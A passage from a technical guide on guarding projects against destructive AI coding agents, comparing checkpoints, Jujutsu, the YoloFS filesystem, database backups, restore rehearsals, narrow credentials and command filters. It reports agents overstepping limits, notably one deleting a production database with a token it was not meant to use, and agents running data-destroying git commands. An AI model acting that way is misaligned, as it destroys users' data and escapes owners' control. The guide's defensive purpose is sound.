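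The feature is off by default. The program stages files with `git add .`, which skips whatever `.gitignore` lists, so `.env` and `dev.sqlite3` are missing from these snapshots too. A restore also returns the whole project to the earlier state and removes new files that aren't in the snapshot. If the developer started a file by hand at 10:03, restoring the 10:00 snapshot would delete it.

Taking snapshots at fixed moments, whatever tool the agent uses, captures some of the changes made by shell commands that would otherwise be missed. Docker's *Snapshots* describes an agent that records the working directory at the start and end of each turn, so the record includes changes a script made during the turn. It would still miss a file that the agent creates and deletes within one turn.

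### Replit's checkpoints and the database

None of these checkpoints would restore rows that an agent deleted from the hosted database. Replit runs both the code and the database, so it can save them together. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each checkpoint includes the database's structure and contents, along with the files and the conversation.

By default, a rollback doesn't restore the database. The user has to select it under additional options, and doing so restores only the development database. The production database needs a separate point-in-time restore, which returns it to its state at a chosen moment.

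That separation is sensible, because rolling back a live database erases every order customers have placed since the checkpoint. But a user who rolls back only the code could end up with the mismatch from the earlier migration example. Replit makes its checkpoints at milestones such as a finished feature, so work done between two milestones may not be in either checkpoint.

### Jujutsu saves without a commit command

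Jujutsu, or `jj`, is a version control system that can use an existing git repository for storage. It removes the need to remember to commit. According to Jujutsu's *Working copy*, most `jj` commands first save the current files as a commit if anything has changed, including new files by default. In the web shop, running `jj st` (the status command) would save `notes.md` as well as the three hours of edits to `checkout.py`. A later `git clean -f` could delete the notes from disk but not from the history.

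NameOcean's *Protecting Your Code from AI Mishaps* (2026) tells developers that "every accidental deletion is preserved". This is too strong. Jujutsu's *jj(1)* puts the snapshot at the beginning of each `jj` command, and an agent that uses only git and the shell never runs one:

| Time | What happens | What Jujutsu has |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The developer runs `jj st` | The 14:00 version |
| 14:00–15:00 | The agent edits `checkout.py` | The 14:00 version |
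| 15:00 | The agent runs `git reset --hard` | The 14:00 version |
| 15:05 | The developer runs `jj st` | The 14:00 version and the files after the reset |

A developer using Jujutsu can lose an hour's work if no snapshot captured it. The developer can prevent this by having the harness run `jj st`, which takes a snapshot, before every command. Jujutsu can also use Watchman, a file-monitoring program, to take snapshots in the background when files change, but this needs setting up.

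Jujutsu never tracks ignored files automatically, so `.env` and `dev.sqlite3` are no safer than under git. It also leaves out new files above a size limit, 1 MiB by default, unless the user raises the limit or adds the file by name, as Jujutsu's *jj-cli 0.41.0* shows. A large dataset may be missing from the saved versions even if nobody ignored it. Because those versions are in the project folder, `rm -rf shop` deletes them too.

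### YoloFS holds changes back until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues built an experimental filesystem, YoloFS, to handle cases that git misses. A filesystem is the part of the operating system that reads and writes files, so every file change goes through it, whichever command caused it.

They argue that git can't do this job because it misses ignored files and files outside the project, and because the agent can delete `.git`. They add that extending git to every file the agent can reach would be slow, because git has to scan folders to find changes, then hash and copy the changed files. Git also looks for changes after they have happened, while a filesystem can intercept them as they happen.

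If the agent runs `git clean -f -x` in the shop under YoloFS, `notes.md`, `.env` and `dev.sqlite3` disappear from the agent's view but stay on the real disk, because YoloFS only marks those paths in a table as empty for the agent. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS first copies the file to a separate store and points the path to the copy, so the original stays intact. It also writes each change to a journal.

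At the end of the session, the user runs `yolo review` to see which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted. `yolo commit` applies the changes to the real disk, and `yolo abort` discards them. Only the user can do either. (This kind of commit has nothing to do with a git commit, and if the agent makes git commits during the session, those are held back too.)

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent a list of what the command changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, so one bad command doesn't mean losing the whole session. If going back was a mistake, the agent can undo that too, because the abandoned changes remain in the journal.

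In each of the 11 tests with hidden damage, an ordinary-looking command in a small project caused the harm. For instance, a code checker deleted source files, and a packaging command deleted the source code after using it. In some projects, the agent could have found the problem by reading a short script. In others, the harmful code was several scripts deep or inside a compiled program.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it reversed the damage in 8 tasks, though nobody had told it to look for destructive changes. After the code checker ran, the agent remarked that deleting two files "seems unusual for a linting tool".

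The 3 tasks in which it accepted the damage included one where a deployment script deleted the `src` folder and one where an installer overwrote `.env` with production defaults. The real files were intact only until the user ran `yolo commit`, so someone had to spot the problem in the final review.

The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, which kept the lists of changes short. A real build can change thousands of files, and one unwanted deletion would be much harder to find among them. The tests show that an agent can often recognize plainly visible damage, but the share of 8 in 11 may not carry over to larger projects.

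On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The user had to step in 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 without YoloFS, mostly because YoloFS doesn't prompt the user about changes inside the project. Each task involved a single file operation, so the results are weak evidence about long sessions.

No filesystem can undo everything an agent does. Restoring files doesn't help once the agent has read a password, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in the home directory, and the user can set a rule for a path that applies to every program. YoloFS also can't take back an email or a request to a cloud provider. It can restore `dev.sqlite3`, which is a file, but not the hosted customer database, which is on another machine where the agent's changes take effect immediately.

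Conflicts between sessions are another gap. If two agents work on `checkout.py` in separate YoloFS sessions, combining their versions is left to other tools.

### Backups outside the agent's reach

The developer needs a backup of the hosted database's data, stored where the agent can't use its credentials to delete it, since PocketOS's ordinary backups seemed to disappear along with the disk they protected.

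How often to make backups depends on how much work the developer can tolerate losing. With a copy every 24 hours, a deletion can lose up to a day of orders, or half a day on average if it is equally likely at any time. Many database services also keep a running log of changes, which lets the developer restore the data to within minutes of the mistake.

A disk snapshot can restore deleted files only if it was taken before the deletion. In *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint*, a test run deleted the user's ignored `data` folder at 18:41. The earliest Windows snapshot was from 23:39, so it contained only the empty folder structure that the test had left behind. The one part that survived had its code on GitHub and its memory files in a backup folder outside the project.

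Old copies also need to be kept for longer than it takes to notice damage. Thirty daily copies would have helped the user whose file had a stray null byte for several days, but a single copy overwritten by each new backup would not have.

Ignored files can go into an ordinary backup of the machine, ideally an encrypted one because `.env` contains passwords. A plain copy of `dev.sqlite3` may be corrupt if the shop writes to the database during copying. SQLite's `.backup` command avoids this.

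### Rehearsing a restore

A restore can fail without appearing to fail. In *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*, Cursor's staff confirmed a bug in which the conversation appeared to revert while the files stayed modified. Antigravity's undo button showed no error when it failed to restore the emptied C files.

The way to find out is to try it before anything has gone wrong. For the web shop, a rehearsal might go like this:

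1. Clone the remote into an empty folder.
2. Recreate `.env` from a password manager or backup.
3. Load the latest database backup into a new, separate database.
4. Point the cloned shop at that database, start it and place a test order.
5. Compare the number of customers and the date of the last order with the live shop.

If the shop doesn't start, some file it needs is probably missing from git. Using a new folder and database matters because restoring over the live ones could destroy good data if the backup is old. The rehearsal also shows how long recovery takes, which is usually a guess until then.

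A rehearsal tests the recovery conditions for the files and data it covers, but it can't make anyone notice damage sooner.

### Credentials that can't do the damage

When git and backups can't reverse an effect, the remaining option is to make it impossible. The shop's agent rarely needs the right to delete customer records, so the developer can create a separate database user for it:

```
GRANT SELECT ON customers, orders TO shop_agent;
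```

In PostgreSQL, a user with only this permission can read the two tables but can't change a row or drop a column, whatever command the agent runs. Adding `UPDATE` would let the agent fix a customer's address, but also blank out all 4,000 phone numbers. Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, because the agent can copy what it reads.

Limiting the agent's credentials works only if it can't find a more powerful one. PocketOS's agent deleted the database with a token it wasn't supposed to use, which was in a file it could read. It is better to keep production passwords off the development machine, though a person or a separate deployment system then has to run the migrations.

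### Written instructions, command filters and a hook that doesn't exist

Standing instructions such as "never run `git reset --hard`" are easy to add and probably prevent some losses, but the model may not follow them. Filters on shell commands are stricter. In *Source file deletion*, Cursor's staff advised blocking `git stash`, `git restore`, `git checkout --`, `git clean -f` and `git reset --hard` as well as `rm`. The list is reasonable, although blocking `git stash` also removes a way to save work. Both measures make mistakes less likely, but neither restores a lost file, so they can supplement commits and backups but can't replace them.

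According to its manual, git can run scripts called hooks before a commit, a rebase or a push, among other operations, but it has no hook that runs before a reset. A popular piece of advice is to install a `pre-reset` hook, but git ignores a script with that name, so the developer gets no protection and no error message. The nearest real hook, `reference-transaction`, can stop a branch from moving. But `git reset --hard` overwrites the files before it moves the branch, so the uncommitted edits are gone by the time the hook runs.

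People who want a `pre-reset` hook can use a hook in the harness instead. Claude Code, for example, can run a script before each tool call and block the call depending on the result. The script runs only for commands that go through the harness, so it wouldn't have stopped the GitPython tool that reset a repository every ten minutes.

### What the measures cost

| Measure | Time | Storage | Interruptions |
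|---|---|---|---|
| Committing after each step | Seconds each time | Little, for source code | None, once it is a habit |
| Protected remote | Minutes to set up | One copy of the history | Legitimate force-pushes fail |
| Worktree for the agent | Setting up the project again | A second set of working files | Merging the branch afterwards |
| Harness checkpoints | Almost none | Grows with use | None |
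| Jujutsu | Learning a new tool | Extra versions of changed files | None |
| YoloFS | Installing it, then a review per session | Copies of changed files | 0.4 per routine task in the tests |
| Database backups | Setup and regular rehearsals | Database size times the number of full copies | None |
| Narrow credentials | Setup for each service | None | Whenever a task needs more access |

Committing takes so little time that frequent commits are easy to justify. Ten commits a day at ten seconds each take 100 seconds, which adds up to three hours over 108 days. The commits make up for that time if they save three hours of work once in that period. These numbers are made up, but they would have to be far off to change the conclusion.

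Storage matters more for automatic snapshots, because they accumulate whether or not anyone uses them. Thirty full daily copies of a 2 GB database, for example, take 60 GB before compression. Nous Research turned checkpoints off by default in its Hermes Agent because, according to its *Checkpoints and /rollback*, most users never roll back and the stored copies take up a fair amount of space over time. That is a reasonable default, but a rarely used safety measure may still be worth having when someone needs it.

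When Zhong and colleagues used YoloFS to read and write a 1 GB file, it ran within 2% of the speed of Ext4, Linux's ordinary filesystem. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the final step of writing more than 100,000 files to disk added 3.5 seconds. The greater drawback is that YoloFS runs only on Linux, so a developer on a Mac or a Windows PC would have to work inside a Linux virtual machine.

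Interruptions may be the biggest drawback of a safeguard, because people turn off whatever annoys them. The user who lost the `data` folder had disabled Cursor's automatic review of commands after too many false alarms. The review might have missed the deletion anyway, since the command was only a test run. Copying the folder to another disk every night would not have interrupted anyone.
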